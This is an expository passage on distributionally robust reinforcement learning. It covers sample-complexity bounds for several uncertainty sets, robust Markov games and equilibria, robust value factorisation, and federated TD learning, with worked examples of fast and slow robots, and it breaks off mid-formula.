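In *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) found that whether guarding against many kernels takes more data than learning about one depends on the shape of the set of kernels. They assume a simulator that can produce a sample for any state and action. Their algorithm estimates the nominal kernel from these samples and then applies the robust Bellman operator to the estimate. They study how many samples it needs to find a policy whose worst-case value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible.

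For $S$ states and $A$ actions, ordinary learning needs about

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, leaving out constants and logarithms. With a total variation set of radius $\sigma$ the number is

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\max\{1-\gamma,\,\sigma\}\,\varepsilon^2},$$

and Shi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do fundamentally better. With $\gamma = 0.95$, robust learning costs the same as ordinary learning up to a radius of 0.05, half as much at 0.10 and a tenth as much at 0.5.

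The saving arises because the adversary narrows the range of values, and a narrower range is easier to estimate. At every step the adversary can send the agent to the worst state with probability $\sigma$, so no starting state can be much better than another. With rewards between 0 and 1, the gap between the best and worst state is at most $1/(1-\gamma(1-\sigma))$, which is the value of driving fast at a failure rate of $\sigma$. At a radius of 0.05 this is 10.26 instead of 20. The saving applies to estimating the worst-case value and does not mean that the designer learns more about the real environment from fewer samples.

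With chi-square sets, by contrast, robust learning never needs fewer samples than ordinary learning, according to bounds that Chen, Chi and colleagues report as sharper than those of 2023. By the same bounds, from a radius of about 1 upwards, it needs roughly $\sigma/(1-\gamma)$ times as many, or about 20 times as many at a radius of 1 and $\gamma=0.95$. The researchers attribute the extra samples to how the set's shape changes with its centre.

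In the robot example, suppose the simulator's failure rate is 1%, but the estimate from a few samples is 0.1%. With a chi-square radius of 0.16, this error lowers the worst-case failure rate from 5% to 1.4%. An estimation error of 0.9 percentage points becomes an error of 3.6 points in the worst-case rate, and the robot drives fast instead of slowly. With a total variation radius of 0.04, the worst-case rate drops only from 5% to 4.1%, and the robot still drives slowly.

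For KL sets, Wang and colleagues narrowed a wide gap between the upper and lower bounds on the number of samples robust learning needs. That number depends on $p_{\min}$, the smallest nonzero probability in the nominal kernel. If the radius is below both $(1-\gamma)^2$ and $p_{\min}$, robust learning needs no more samples than ordinary learning. For a simulator with a 1% failure rate, that allows a radius of 0.0025, which covers real failure rates up to about 1.8%. Covering 5% takes a radius of 0.041, which is the radius that matters to this robot. At that radius, the new upper bound is about 25 times the number of samples ordinary learning needs, while the lower bound is still the ordinary number, so it is still uncertain how many extra samples robustness requires.

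Learning becomes easy again when the KL set is very large. Once the radius reaches $\log(1/p_{\min})$, which is 4.6 for this robot, the adversary can make every fast step fail. The learner then only has to find out which next states are possible, which takes about $SA/p_{\min}$ samples regardless of the required accuracy.

For average rewards, Yang and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors. If the tolerated error $\varepsilon$ is larger than about $\sigma H_0$, the number of samples needed is $SA/\varepsilon^2$ times the smaller of the nominal and robust bias spans. Below that tolerance, $\sigma H_\sigma^2$ is added to the smaller span, where $H_\sigma$ is the robust span. For the robot with a mechanic, both spans are 20 and the extra term is 4, so the learner needs a fifth more samples. Earlier bounds for this problem grew with the square of the span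 even when the radius was tiny.

All these results assume that the learner can request a sample for any state and action. A robot in operation can sample only the states and actions along its own path, and the next states it observes follow the nominal kernel, not the worst-case one. Jiao and Li (2025), in *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, solve this problem for total variation sets by sometimes replacing a high-value observed next state with a fixed state before updating the Q-function, so that the edited observations follow the worst-case kernel.

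In the simulator without failures, this would mean recording one fast step in 20 as a failure, even though the robot survived. The average target is then $1+0.95\times0.95V$, and the estimate settles at 10.26. The algorithm stores one number per state and action instead of a whole kernel, and its data requirement is no larger than the known bound for ordinary Q-learning. But the bound is inversely proportional to the share of time the path spends on its rarest state-action pair, so it is infinite if training never visits some pair.

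### States that training never reaches

The worst case may lead to states that the agent rarely sees in training. Ordinary learning can neglect these states because they contribute almost nothing to the return. A robust policy has to act well in them because the adversary will send the agent there, but the agent has little or no experience to draw on. He et al. call this lack of experience an information deficit.

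Earlier work avoided the problem by assuming fail-states, which earn nothing and which the agent can never leave. Under total variation, the adversary then moves probability from all other states to the fail-states. No other state becomes more common than in training, and the agent's actions make no difference once it is in a fail-state. The running example satisfies this assumption.

Suppose instead that a robot can drive back after leaving the track, but only one of ten manoeuvres works. If the simulated robot leaves the track once in 10,000 fast steps, it needs about 100,000 fast steps to try each manoeuvre once. With a total variation radius of 0.05, the adversary can make it leave the track once in 20 fast steps, so choosing the right manoeuvre becomes important.

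He and colleagues measure the difficulty by the largest ratio, over all policies, times and states, between the probability of visiting a state in the worst case and in training:

$$C_{\text{vr}}=\sup_{\pi,h,s}\ \frac{q_h^{\pi}(s)}{d_h^{\pi}(s)}.$$

Here $q_h^\pi(s)$ is the probability of being in state $s$ at step $h$ under the worst-case kernel, and $d_h^\pi(s)$ is the same probability under the nominal one. Their ratio is 1 in ordinary learning and about 500 in the example after one fast step.

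Their algorithm, ORBIT, estimates the kernel from counts of what it observes in the training environment and applies a robust Bellman update to that estimate. It also adds a bonus for rarely tried actions so that it keeps exploring them. Its total shortfall in worst-case value over $K$ training episodes grows like $\sqrt{C_{\text{vr}}K}$. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid this dependence on $C_{\text{vr}}$ and $K$. In the hardest cases they construct, the ratio grows exponentially with the number of actions, and so does the amount of training needed.

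In *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) need neither fail-states nor a limit on this ratio. They focus on chi-square and KL sets and argue that rarely visited states cause no trouble under them. This is largely right for a single step under a chi-square set. At a radius of 0.16, the adversary can raise the probability of leaving the track from 0.01% to only about 0.4%, and an event with a much smaller probability would stay negligible.

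It seems too strong as a general statement. The ratio in this example is 41 for one rare step and about 1,700 for a state two such steps away. He and colleagues prove their lower bound for chi-square and KL sets too. The guarantee that Ghosh and colleagues give for KL sets also contains the factor $e^{2H^2}$, where $H$ is the length of an episode. For ten steps this factor has 87 digits, so the bound shows that learning is possible but is too large to give a useful estimate of how long it takes.

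### Robust and ordinary policies as conditions get worse

He and colleagues also compared robust and ordinary policies directly, training both in a small simulated environment with five states, five actions and three-step episodes, then testing them in increasingly perturbed versions of it. The ordinary policy's return fell steeply. The robust policies were less sensitive, but they did not all outperform the ordinary one until the perturbation exceeded 0.6. The fast and slow robots follow the same pattern, with the crossing point at a failure rate of 3.5%.

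In a second test, the agent crossed a frozen lake, a grid with holes that end the episode. The robust policies did better in most of the perturbed versions. Ghosh and colleagues report good results under large shifts on the same task and on a gambling problem. These environments are small enough to store a separate value for every state, and the experimenters chose the perturbations. The results confirm that robust policies lose less as conditions get worse, but the tests did not measure how often a real machine meets conditions beyond the crossing point.

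### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

The usual objection to robust methods is that they prepare for environments that could not exist. Ou and Bi (2024) note in their review, *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, that rectangularity makes the problem solvable but has a reputation for conservatism. Rectangularity lets the adversary choose the worst outcome for each state and action separately, even if a single cause governs them all in reality.

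An example by Grand-Clément shows how much reward this can lose. At every other step, an agent presses one of two buttons. One earns a reward of 1 on the next step and the other earns nothing, but the agent doesn't know which one earns the reward. With a discount factor of 0.95, always pressing the rewarding button gives a total discounted reward of 9.74.

If the wiring is fixed, the agent can press a button at random, see what happens and choose correctly from then on, for a worst-case value of 9.27. If the adversary can also choose a wiring that changes at random at every press, the agent learns nothing useful from experience and can do no better than guess, for a worst-case value of 4.87. Under $(s,a)$-rectangularity, the adversary can set each button's outcome separately and make both earn nothing, so every policy has a worst-case value of 0. The worst-case criterion then gives no reason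 to prefer one policy over another, even though a single press would reveal the right button if the wiring were fixed.

The buttons also show that worst-case planning gains nothing from memory, unlike the adaptive policies that engineers train in randomised simulators. This is because a rectangular adversary's best choice at each state and action depends only on the values of the next states, not on what the agent has learned about its environment.

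*Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes several uncertainty sets that link transitions while preserving the Bellman equation. In an $r$-rectangular set, the next-state probabilities are mixtures of a few shared factors. The adversary chooses each factor separately, but one factor influences many states at once, and an optimal deterministic policy always exists. An $(s+r)$-rectangular set uses shared factors for some states and separate choices for the others. This suits a robot whose grip depends on the same wet floor throughout one hall while conditions elsewhere vary independently. To build these sets, the designer has to know which transitions share a cause, which isn't necessary for a set defined only by a radius.

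## What changes when several controllers act in the same environment?

When two robots learn the same task on separate tracks, one robot's actions don't affect the other's failure rate, and the two interact only if they share what they learn. Most federated learning assumes this arrangement. When the robots are on the same track, each is part of the other's environment.

Suppose a fast step fails 1% of the time when the other robot drives slowly, and more often when both drive fast. Slow steps never fail. If a robot breaks down, a replacement that drives in the same way takes over, so the other robot's conditions don't change. The table shows what one robot earns.

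| This robot | Other robot slow | Other robot fast, 3% failures | Other robot fast, 5% failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 16.8 | 12.7 | 10.3 |
| Slow | 12 | 12 | 12 |

At a 3% failure rate, each robot does better driving fast, whatever the other does. At 5%, a robot does better driving slowly if the other drives fast, and the only stable arrangements with fixed speeds have one fast robot and one slow one. If the simulator's rate is 3% and the real rate is 5%, both robots drive fast and earn 20.5 together, whereas one fast and one slow robot would earn 28.8. This loss of 8.3 is much larger than the 1.7 that a single robot lost by driving fast at a 5% failure rate.

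### Small changes that tip the balance

A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty*, show that a small change in the environment can abruptly change the equilibrium. In their example, a fisherman chooses between legal and illegal fishing, and a police officer decides whether to patrol. The fisherman loses 1 per round if he fishes legally. If he fishes illegally, he loses 20 when he is punished, which happens with probability $p$, and nothing otherwise. He therefore fishes illegally if $p$ is 0.049 and legally if it is 0.051. The officer patrols in the first case but not in the second. The fisherman loses his licence after 100 punishments, so two cities with nearly the same $p$ end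 up with very different outcomes.

The difference barely affects the fisherman, whose expected cost per round is 0.98 in one city and 1 in the other, but the officer's reward falls from 2.9 to 1. When an agent is almost indifferent between two actions, switching between them can have little effect on its own results and a large effect, good or bad, on someone else's.

If both players guard against values of $p$ up to 0.005 away from the estimate, the fisherman fishes legally in both cities. Shi and colleagues present this as a gain in stability, but guarding against this error only moves the tipping point from 0.05 to 0.045, so cities with estimates of 0.044 and 0.046 would again have different equilibria.

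Mismatch may also spread from agent to agent. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop in which a disturbance changes one agent's behaviour, the others react, and their reactions change the first agent's environment again. The paper gives this loop as a reason for the work but does not measure it.

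### Lost synchrony

Most multi-agent simulators collect one action from every agent and then compute the next state for all of them at once, but real robots finish their actions at different times. *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small robot car that takes about a second to move forward one block from a standstill, and less if it is already moving. When the next time step begins, some cars are ready for a new action and others are still finishing the old one. The same joint action can then lead to a different next state than in the simulator, even if the simulator models each car correctly.

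Zhao and colleagues trained cars to build letters together from blocks and ramps. They succeeded in 97% of trials in the training simulator, but only 47% of 30 trials in a slower, more realistic simulator where they acted asynchronously. The second simulator also had continuous motion and sensing, so asynchrony may not explain the whole drop. Replacing 30% of actions with a stop during training, a form of domain randomisation, raised the success rate to only 50%.

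Zhao and colleagues got better results by running the trained policy in the realistic simulator, recording the states it reached, and starting further training in the fast simulator from those states. This raised the success rate to 67%, or 77% when combined with the random stops. The fast simulator still moved all the cars in step, so they learned how to recover from the unfamiliar states that asynchrony produces, but not how to anticipate them.

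Engineers can also make the agents act at the same time. In *IDEA*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace lost synchrony to clock drift, slow sensors, unequal on-board computers and communication delays. In their system, each vehicle reports when it is ready, and one of them signals the start of the next action. With two real vehicles, this removed the timing differences, but tasks took longer. The team has to wait for its slowest member, and presumably stalls if a message is lost. *Decoupled Delay Compensation* (2026) instead adds a learned filter that estimates the current state from late or missing messages. The filter works with policies that have already been trained and doesn't change when the agents act.

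### Robust Markov games

A Markov game extends the Markov decision process to several agents. The next state depends on the joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1,\dots,a_n)$, and each agent has its own reward function. In a robust Markov game, each agent also has its own uncertainty set, with a radius $\sigma_i$ around the nominal kernel:

$$\mathcal{U}_i=\prod_{s,\mathbf{a}}\left\{p: D\big(p,P^0(\cdot\mid s,\mathbf{a})\big)\le\sigma_i\right\},\qquad V_i^{\pi,\sigma_i}(s)=\min_{P\in\mathcal{U}_i}V_i^{\pi,P}(s).$$

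Here $V_i^{\pi,\sigma_i}$ is agent $i$'s worst-case value when all agents follow the joint policy $\pi$. The sets are rectangular, so each agent's worst-case values satisfy a robust Bellman equation like the single-agent one, except that the adversary chooses separately for every joint action.

In a robust Nash equilibrium, the agents choose their actions independently, and none can raise its own worst-case value by changing its policy alone:

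$$V_i^{\pi,\sigma_i}(s)\ \ge\ \max_{\pi_i'}\,V_i^{(\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i}),\sigma_i}(s)\qquad\text{for every agent } i \text{ and state } s,$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of the others. Shi and colleagues describe this as a game among $2n$ players, because every agent faces an adversary of its own. The adversaries can make different choices, so agents in the same place may plan for different worlds. In a chase, for example, the pursuer guards against a floor that favours the evader, and the evader against one that favours the pursuer. The game may be zero-sum under any single kernel, but the two worst-case values need not add up to zero.

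Suppose a robot on the shared track has a nominal failure rate of 1% when only it drives fast and 3% when both robots do. Each robot guards against failure rates up to two percentage points higher on fast steps. The worst-case rates are then 3% and 5%, so driving fast is worth 12.7 if the other robot drives slowly and 10.3 if it drives fast. In equilibrium, one robot drives fast and the other slowly, which is also the best arrangement if the real rate is 5%.

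If only one robot is cautious, it is always the one that slows down. The other robot drives fast regardless, and the cautious one expects at least 12 from driving slowly but only 10.3 from also driving fast. If the simulator was right, the cautious robot earns 12 and the other earns 16.8. An agent's radius therefore affects how well each agent is protected and how they divide the rewards.

When both robots are cautious, they still have to settle which one drives fast. A correlated policy settles this with a shared random signal, like a traffic light. If the real rate is 5% and the light picks one robot at random at every step to drive fast, each robot earns 14.6. A robot that ignored the light would earn 12.7 by always driving fast or 12 by always driving slowly, so neither robot gains by ignoring it. A policy with this property is a coarse correlated equilibrium. A correlated equilibrium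 is stricter: no agent gains by deviating even after seeing its own signal. The robust versions of both equilibria replace ordinary values with worst-case ones.

These weaker equilibria can be easier to compute. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard in general, which means that no efficient algorithm is known and computer scientists doubt that one exists. For a one-step game, a computer can find a correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium efficiently by solving a linear program, but the agents then need a shared signal when they act.

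### The number of joint actions

A robust method has to account for how the environment responds to joint actions, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten robots with five actions each have $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, joint actions in every state.

The algorithm that Shi and colleagues propose samples every joint action in every state from a simulator, estimates the kernel, and works backwards from the last step. At each step it computes the worst-case values and finds an equilibrium for them. For total variation sets it needs about

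$$\frac{S H^3 D\,\prod_i A_i}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad D=\min\{H,\,1/\min_i\sigma_i\},$$

samples to ensure that no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating. Here $S$ is the number of states, $H$ the length of an episode and $A_i$ the number of agent $i$'s actions. Their lower bound has the same form but contains only the largest $A_i$ in place of the product, which left open whether the exponential growth was necessary.

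Farhat and colleagues study agents that have no simulator and must learn from episodes in the nominal environment. They measure regret by finding the most that any agent could have gained in the worst case by changing its own policy in each episode, then adding up these amounts. For total variation uncertainty sets, they construct a game in which every algorithm's regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes $K$, so the agents never learn the equilibrium. The adversary in this game sends the agents to states that never occur in training, the same obstacle that a single robust agent faces.

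They also prove that some games are hard without such states. In these games, the regret for robust Nash equilibria is at least of order

$$\sqrt{K\,\prod_i A_i}.$$

The agents then need at least about $\prod_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to bring the average gain from deviating below $\varepsilon$. For the ten robots and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is roughly a billion episodes.

Their own algorithm, MORNAVI, gives a bonus to rarely tried joint actions, as ORBIT does for a single agent. For total variation sets they assume fail-states, and the algorithm then needs about as many samples as the one that uses a simulator. KL sets don't require this assumption, but their bound contains the same enormous factor $e^{2H^2}$ as the single-agent bound.

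Farhat and colleagues argue that the product of action counts may be unavoidable, because an agent has to know the whole kernel to find the worst case. Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proves that it is avoidable for robust coarse correlated equilibria when a simulator is available. His algorithm needs about

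$$\frac{S\,A_{\max}H^5D^4}{\varepsilon^4}$$

samples, where $A_{\max}$ is the largest number of actions that any one agent has.

One difficulty is that the average of several worst-case values can differ from the worst-case value of the averaged transitions. Suppose the other agents choose at random between two actions, one leading to a state worth 0 and the other to a state worth 1, and an adversary can move half the probability. The worst-case values are 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25. If the learner averages the two transitions first, each state has a probability of one half, and the adversary can move everything to the state worth 0. An agent that learned only the average effect of its own action would therefore get a value of 0 instead of 0.25. It also cannot learn from single transitions, as ordinary algorithms do, because no formula applied to one observed next state gives the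 right worst-case value on average.

Wang's algorithm runs a repeated game in each state, working backward from the end of the episode. In every round, each agent draws an action from its current strategy, and the simulator returns a batch of $n$ next states for that joint action. Every agent computes its own worst-case value from this same batch and adjusts only the weight of the action it just played. The average error of the value computed from the batch is at most the spread of the next-state values divided by $2\sqrt{n}$, regardless of the number of states. The correlated policy for each state is the average of the strategies over all rounds.

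However, Wang's bound grows faster than the older one as the required accuracy tightens and episodes get longer. For the ten robots, with episodes of ten steps and a radius of 0.1, Wang's bound is about 20 times smaller if a gain of 1 from deviating is tolerable, leaving out constants and logarithms. For a tolerance of 0.1, it is about five times larger. With twelve robots, it is smaller at both tolerances.

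His theorem also assumes known rewards and a finite number of states. The lower bound of Farhat and colleagues concerns Nash equilibria and agents without a simulator, so the theorem does not contradict it. Wang points out that exponential growth is expected for Nash equilibria even in ordinary games. It seems to be an open question whether agents without a simulator can learn a robust coarse correlated equilibrium without exponential growth or strong extra assumptions.

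An earlier method, from *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), avoids the product by changing the uncertainty set. It centers each agent's set on the kernel averaged over the other agents' actions. In the two-state example, this gives 0 instead of 0.25, so the method needs fewer samples partly because it solves a more pessimistic problem.

| Result | Source of data | Equilibrium | Samples needed |
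|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Simulator | Nash, correlated, coarse correlated | $SH^3D\prod_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Farhat and colleagues | Episodes, with fail-states | Nash, correlated, coarse correlated | $SH^3D\prod_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ |
| *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* | Simulator, set around the averaged kernel | Coarse correlated | $SH^6D\sum_i A_i/\varepsilon^4$ |
| Wang | Simulator | Coarse correlated | $SA_{\max}H^5D^4/\varepsilon^4$ |

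### Cooperative teams and value factorisation

Robots that belong to one owner usually share a reward. On the shared track with failure rates of 1% and 3%, self-interested robots both drive fast and earn 25.5 in total, although they would earn 28.8 if one of them slowed down. A cooperative team should learn to slow one robot down.

The standard approach is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the algorithm sees what all agents observe and do. In use, each agent chooses its action from its own history $h_i$ of observations and actions. To make this possible, the algorithm learns a joint Q-function $Q_{\text{tot}}$ for the team together with an individual one, $Q_i$, for each agent. They have to satisfy the individual-global-max condition, under which the agents' separate best choices add up to a best joint action:

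$$\Big(\arg\max_{a_1}Q_1(h_1,a_1),\dots,\arg\max_{a_n}Q_n(h_n,a_n)\Big)\in\arg\max_{\mathbf{a}}Q_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}).$$

Each of the ten robots then compares five actions, instead of the team comparing 9.8 million joint actions. VDN enforces the condition by making $Q_{\text{tot}}$ the sum of the individual values. QMIX allows any combination in which $Q_{\text{tot}}$ never falls when an individual value rises, and QTRAN uses looser constraints.

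*Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (Qu, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) shows that the condition can fail if each agent plans for its own worst case. In the paper's example, two agents each choose action 1 or 2, and one of two kernels is the true one.

| Joint action | Team value, kernel 1 | Team value, kernel 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
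| (1, 1) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| (1, 2) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| (2, 1) | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (2, 2) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Suppose the team value is the sum of two agents' individual values under either kernel. For actions 1 and 2, agent 1's values are 0 and 0.3 under kernel 1, and 0.2 and 0.1 under kernel 2. Agent 2's values are 0.7 and 0.4 under kernel 1, and 0.5 and 0.6 under kernel 2. If each agent considers only its own worst case, agent 1 compares 0 with 0.1 and chooses action 2, while agent 2 compares 0.5 with 0.4 and chooses action 1. Together, these choices guarantee the team only 0.6, although other joint actions guarantee 0.7. The team loses value because the agents prepare for different kernels.

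Qu and colleagues therefore derive all the individual values from one shared kernel, the one that is worst for the team. They prove that the agents' separate choices then form a robustly best joint action if the uncertainty set is rectangular. With only the two kernels of the example, the method fails, because the agents would choose (2, 1) under kernel 1 and (1, 2) under kernel 2, and both joint actions have worst-case values below 0.7. A rectangular set also contains a third kernel, which combines the 0.4 for (1, 2) with the 0.6 for (2, 1). Individual values that fit this kernel can lead both agents to choose action 1, which guarantees 0.7.

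They extend the proof to VDN, QMIX and QTRAN by assuming that every kernel in the set allows the relevant factorisation. This is almost never true for VDN, because a rectangular adversary can lower the value of one joint action without changing the others, and the team value is then no longer a sum of the agents' individual values. The assumption also fails for QMIX under the third kernel, because which action is better for one agent depends on what the other does. The same is true of the two robots on the track. The evidence for using the method with VDN and QMIX is therefore mostly experimental.

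In practice the change to the algorithms is small. With a contamination set of size $\rho$ and fail-states worth 0, the training target for the joint value becomes

$$r+\gamma(1-\rho)\,Q_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf{h}',\bar{\mathbf{a}}'),$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{a}}'$ collects the agents' separate best choices at the next step. This is the ordinary target with a lower discount factor. The total variation version needs an additional learned function to find the worst case.

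### Experiments with robust factorisation

Qu and colleagues tested the method on controlling heating and cooling in simulated buildings. They trained each algorithm in one climate and season and tested it in others. They compared the method with ordinary factorisation and GroupDR, an existing robust method that trains on several environments. The table gives normalised returns, averaged over five training runs.

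| Test conditions | Method | VDN | QMIX | QTRAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New season | Ordinary | 0.877 | 0.895 | 0.816 |
| | GroupDR | 0.624 | 0.499 | 0.508 |
| | Robust, total variation | 0.898 | 0.916 | 0.861 |
| | Robust, contamination | 0.869 | 0.911 | 0.825 |
| New season and climate | Ordinary | 0.440 | 0.478 | 0.654 |
| | GroupDR | 0.624 | 0.383 | 0.520 |
| | Robust, total variation | 0.627 | 0.520 | 0.733 |
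| | Robust, contamination | 0.551 | 0.500 | 0.682 |

The total variation version beat ordinary factorisation in every column. Under the larger shift, the gains were 43%, 9% and 12%. Only the 43% gain clearly exceeds the variation between runs, and GroupDR did equally well in that case. Qu and colleagues chose the radius by testing in two further climates, so the robust methods were tuned with some information about the kind of shift to expect.

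They also report that robustness did not necessarily lower returns in the training environment, and sometimes raised them. Their explanation is that planning for the worst case also reduces errors that arise because each agent sees only part of the situation. If that holds more widely, planning for the worst case may lower returns in the training environment less for a team than for a single robot.

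The other test was a battle in the video game StarCraft II, in which the agents control a small team of units. Qu and colleagues added random noise to the enemy positions that the agents observed. Robust versions of VDN and QMIX won more often than the ordinary ones when the radius was small, but their advantage shrank when the radius was large. The result is encouraging because the theory does not cover this case, since it assumes that the agents' observations together reveal the full state, and noisy observations do not.

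### Large state spaces, timing and teammates

Most guarantees for robust Markov games apply to a finite set of states, but robots have continuous positions and speeds. Two papers go further. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) lets each agent approximate its values by a linear function of given features, and avoids exponential growth in the number of agents. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) allows broader classes of functions for agents that learn by interaction. Its bounds need extra conditions, roughly that training in the nominal environment covers the features that matter in the worst case. For linear zero-sum games, it also assumes that worst-case values stay linear in the features, which holds automatically only when there is no adversary.

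None of these models represents timing. A robust Markov game advances all agents in the same time step, and its adversary can only redistribute probability among states in the model. If the model has no state for a car halfway through its last move, a larger radius will not prepare the team for it. Engineers would have to add unfinished actions to the state, much as they add recent commands to handle delays.

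The guarantees also assume that the other agents follow the joint policy. Suppose the cautious robot expects a slow partner and drives fast, with a guaranteed value of 12.7. If the partner also drives fast, the failure rate can reach 5% while staying within the uncertainty set, and the robot then earns 10.3.

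## When does averaging across agents remove the bias?

In federated reinforcement learning, each robot learns on its own track. It estimates values from its own experience and sends them to a server, which averages the estimates from all the robots and returns the result. A single agent that learns in the wrong environment keeps some error however much data it collects. If a hundred agents each learn in an environment that is wrong in a different way, averaging might cancel their errors, depending on how the environments are distributed around the true one and which environment counts as the true one.

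### The FedTD(0) algorithm

Beikmohammadi and colleagues study this question for a fixed policy. All $N$ agents follow the policy, earn the same rewards and try to learn the value function $V$ of one common kernel $P$. Agent $i$ can observe only its own distorted kernel $\hat P_i$. The algorithm, FedTD(0), repeats four steps:

1. The server sends its current estimate $V_t$ to every agent, and each agent adopts it in place of its own.
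2. Each agent takes $K$ steps in its own environment. After every step it applies the TD(0) update, with step size $\alpha$, to the state it has just left.
3. Each agent sends the server the total change in its estimate over the $K$ steps. The states and rewards it observed stay with the agent.
4. The server averages the changes and adds a fraction $\beta$ of the average to its own estimate:

$$V_{t+1} = V_t + \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(V_{t,i}^{(K)} - V_t\right).$$

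With $\beta = 1$, the server sets the shared estimate to the mean of the agents' estimates. A smaller $\beta$ makes the shared estimate change more slowly and reduces its noise.

Suppose two robots always drive fast, one on a track where it never fails and the other on a track where 10% of fast steps end in failure. They average their estimates after every step, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$, and the shared estimate is 10. The robot that never fails raises its copy by 0.05. The other lowers its copy by 0.045 on average, so the shared estimate rises by 0.0025 on average. The two changes cancel when the estimate reaches 10.26, which is the value of driving fast at a failure rate of 5%, a rate that neither robot has.

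### Centred errors and shared errors

When agents average after every step, the server's estimate moves, on average, like that of a single agent whose kernel is the mean of theirs,

$$\bar P = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \hat P_i .$$

The remaining bias then depends only on $\bar P - P$, by the exact error formula for one agent. Each agent's kernel can be written as $\hat P_i = P + B + E_i$, where $B$ is the error common to all agents and $E_i$ is agent $i$'s own deviation, which is zero on average. Averaging shrinks the contribution of the $E_i$ but does not change $B$.

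Beikmohammadi and colleagues assume that there is no shared error. Their condition is

$$\left\|\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \hat P_i - P\right\|_2^2 \le \frac{\Lambda^2}{N},$$

so the mean kernel approaches the true one at the rate $1/\sqrt N$. For any single $N$ this would be an empty condition, because a large enough $\Lambda$ always satisfies it. What matters is that the same $\Lambda$ has to work however many agents join. They justify it by supposing that the agents' kernels are independent draws from a distribution whose mean is $P$.

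Suppose fast steps fail 5% of the time on the real track, and several engineers each build a simulator of it. In the centred case, each simulator's failure rate is equally likely to be 3% or 7%. In the other case, it is equally likely to be 0% or 4%, because all the engineers overlooked the same cause of failure. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error of the simulators' average failure rate, in percentage points.

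| Number of simulators | Rates of 3% or 7% | Rates of 0% or 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 3.0 |

With 100 centred simulators, the estimated value of driving fast will be close to the true 10.26. It will be close to 14.5 with 100 of the other kind, so the robot will drive fast when it should drive slowly. If every simulator has a failure rate of zero, the estimate is 20 regardless of the number of agents.

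The simulators' errors need to be independent as well as centred on zero. If 100 simulators run on four physics engines, and the errors come entirely from the engines, averaging all 100 is no more accurate than averaging one from each engine. *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests replacing the plain average with weights that depend on how similar the agents' environments are. This could help when some environments are much further from the truth than others, but it can't remove an error that all the simulators share, such as omitting failures.

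A federation also cannot detect a shared error by comparing its agents. If their simulators all have a failure rate of zero, the agents will all estimate the same value, 20. A little data from the real track would be more informative, since a run of 60 fast steps there has a 95% chance of including at least one failure.

### The federated error bound

For independent sampling, Beikmohammadi and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

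$$\|e_t\|_2 \le \underbrace{\rho^t\|e_0\|_2}_{\text{starting error}} + \underbrace{\frac{B_1}{\sqrt N}}_{\text{mean kernel}} + \underbrace{\alpha^2B_2}_{\text{drift}} + \underbrace{\frac{4\beta\alpha\sqrt{tK}}{\sqrt N\,(1-\gamma)}\,L^3}_{\text{sampling noise}}.$$

Here $e_t = V_t - V$ is the error after $t$ rounds and $L$ is a factor that grows very slowly with $t$ and $K$. Writing $q = 1-\alpha(1-\gamma)$ for the factor by which one local step shrinks an old error, the other quantities are

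$$\rho = 1-\beta+\beta q^K,\qquad B_1 = \frac{\gamma\Lambda\sqrt{|S|}}{(1-\gamma)^2(1-q^K)},\qquad B_2 = \frac{\gamma^2 C\Delta\sqrt{|S|}}{(1-\gamma)(1-q^K)}.$$

As in the single-agent theorem, $\Delta$ bounds how far any agent's kernel is from the true one. The constant $C$ is $\exp(K(C_P+C_\mu))$, where $C_P$ and $C_\mu$ bound the norms of the powers of the agents' matrices and of the true matrix.

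With the settings used in most of the experiments ($\gamma=0.8$, $\alpha=0.01$, $\beta=0.4$, $K=5$), the starting error halves about every 174 rounds. The upper bound on the noise falls with the number of agents but grows with the number of rounds, so a longer run needs a smaller $\beta$.

The drift term exists because each agent's estimate moves towards the values of its own environment between rounds. After several local steps, the estimate depends on powers of that agent's kernel, and averaging these powers across agents does not give the same powers of the average kernel. There is no drift when agents take only one local step per round ($K=1$).

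For Markovian sampling, the noise term becomes

$$\frac{\beta}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{2\tau_\beta}{1-\gamma}+t\beta\right),$$

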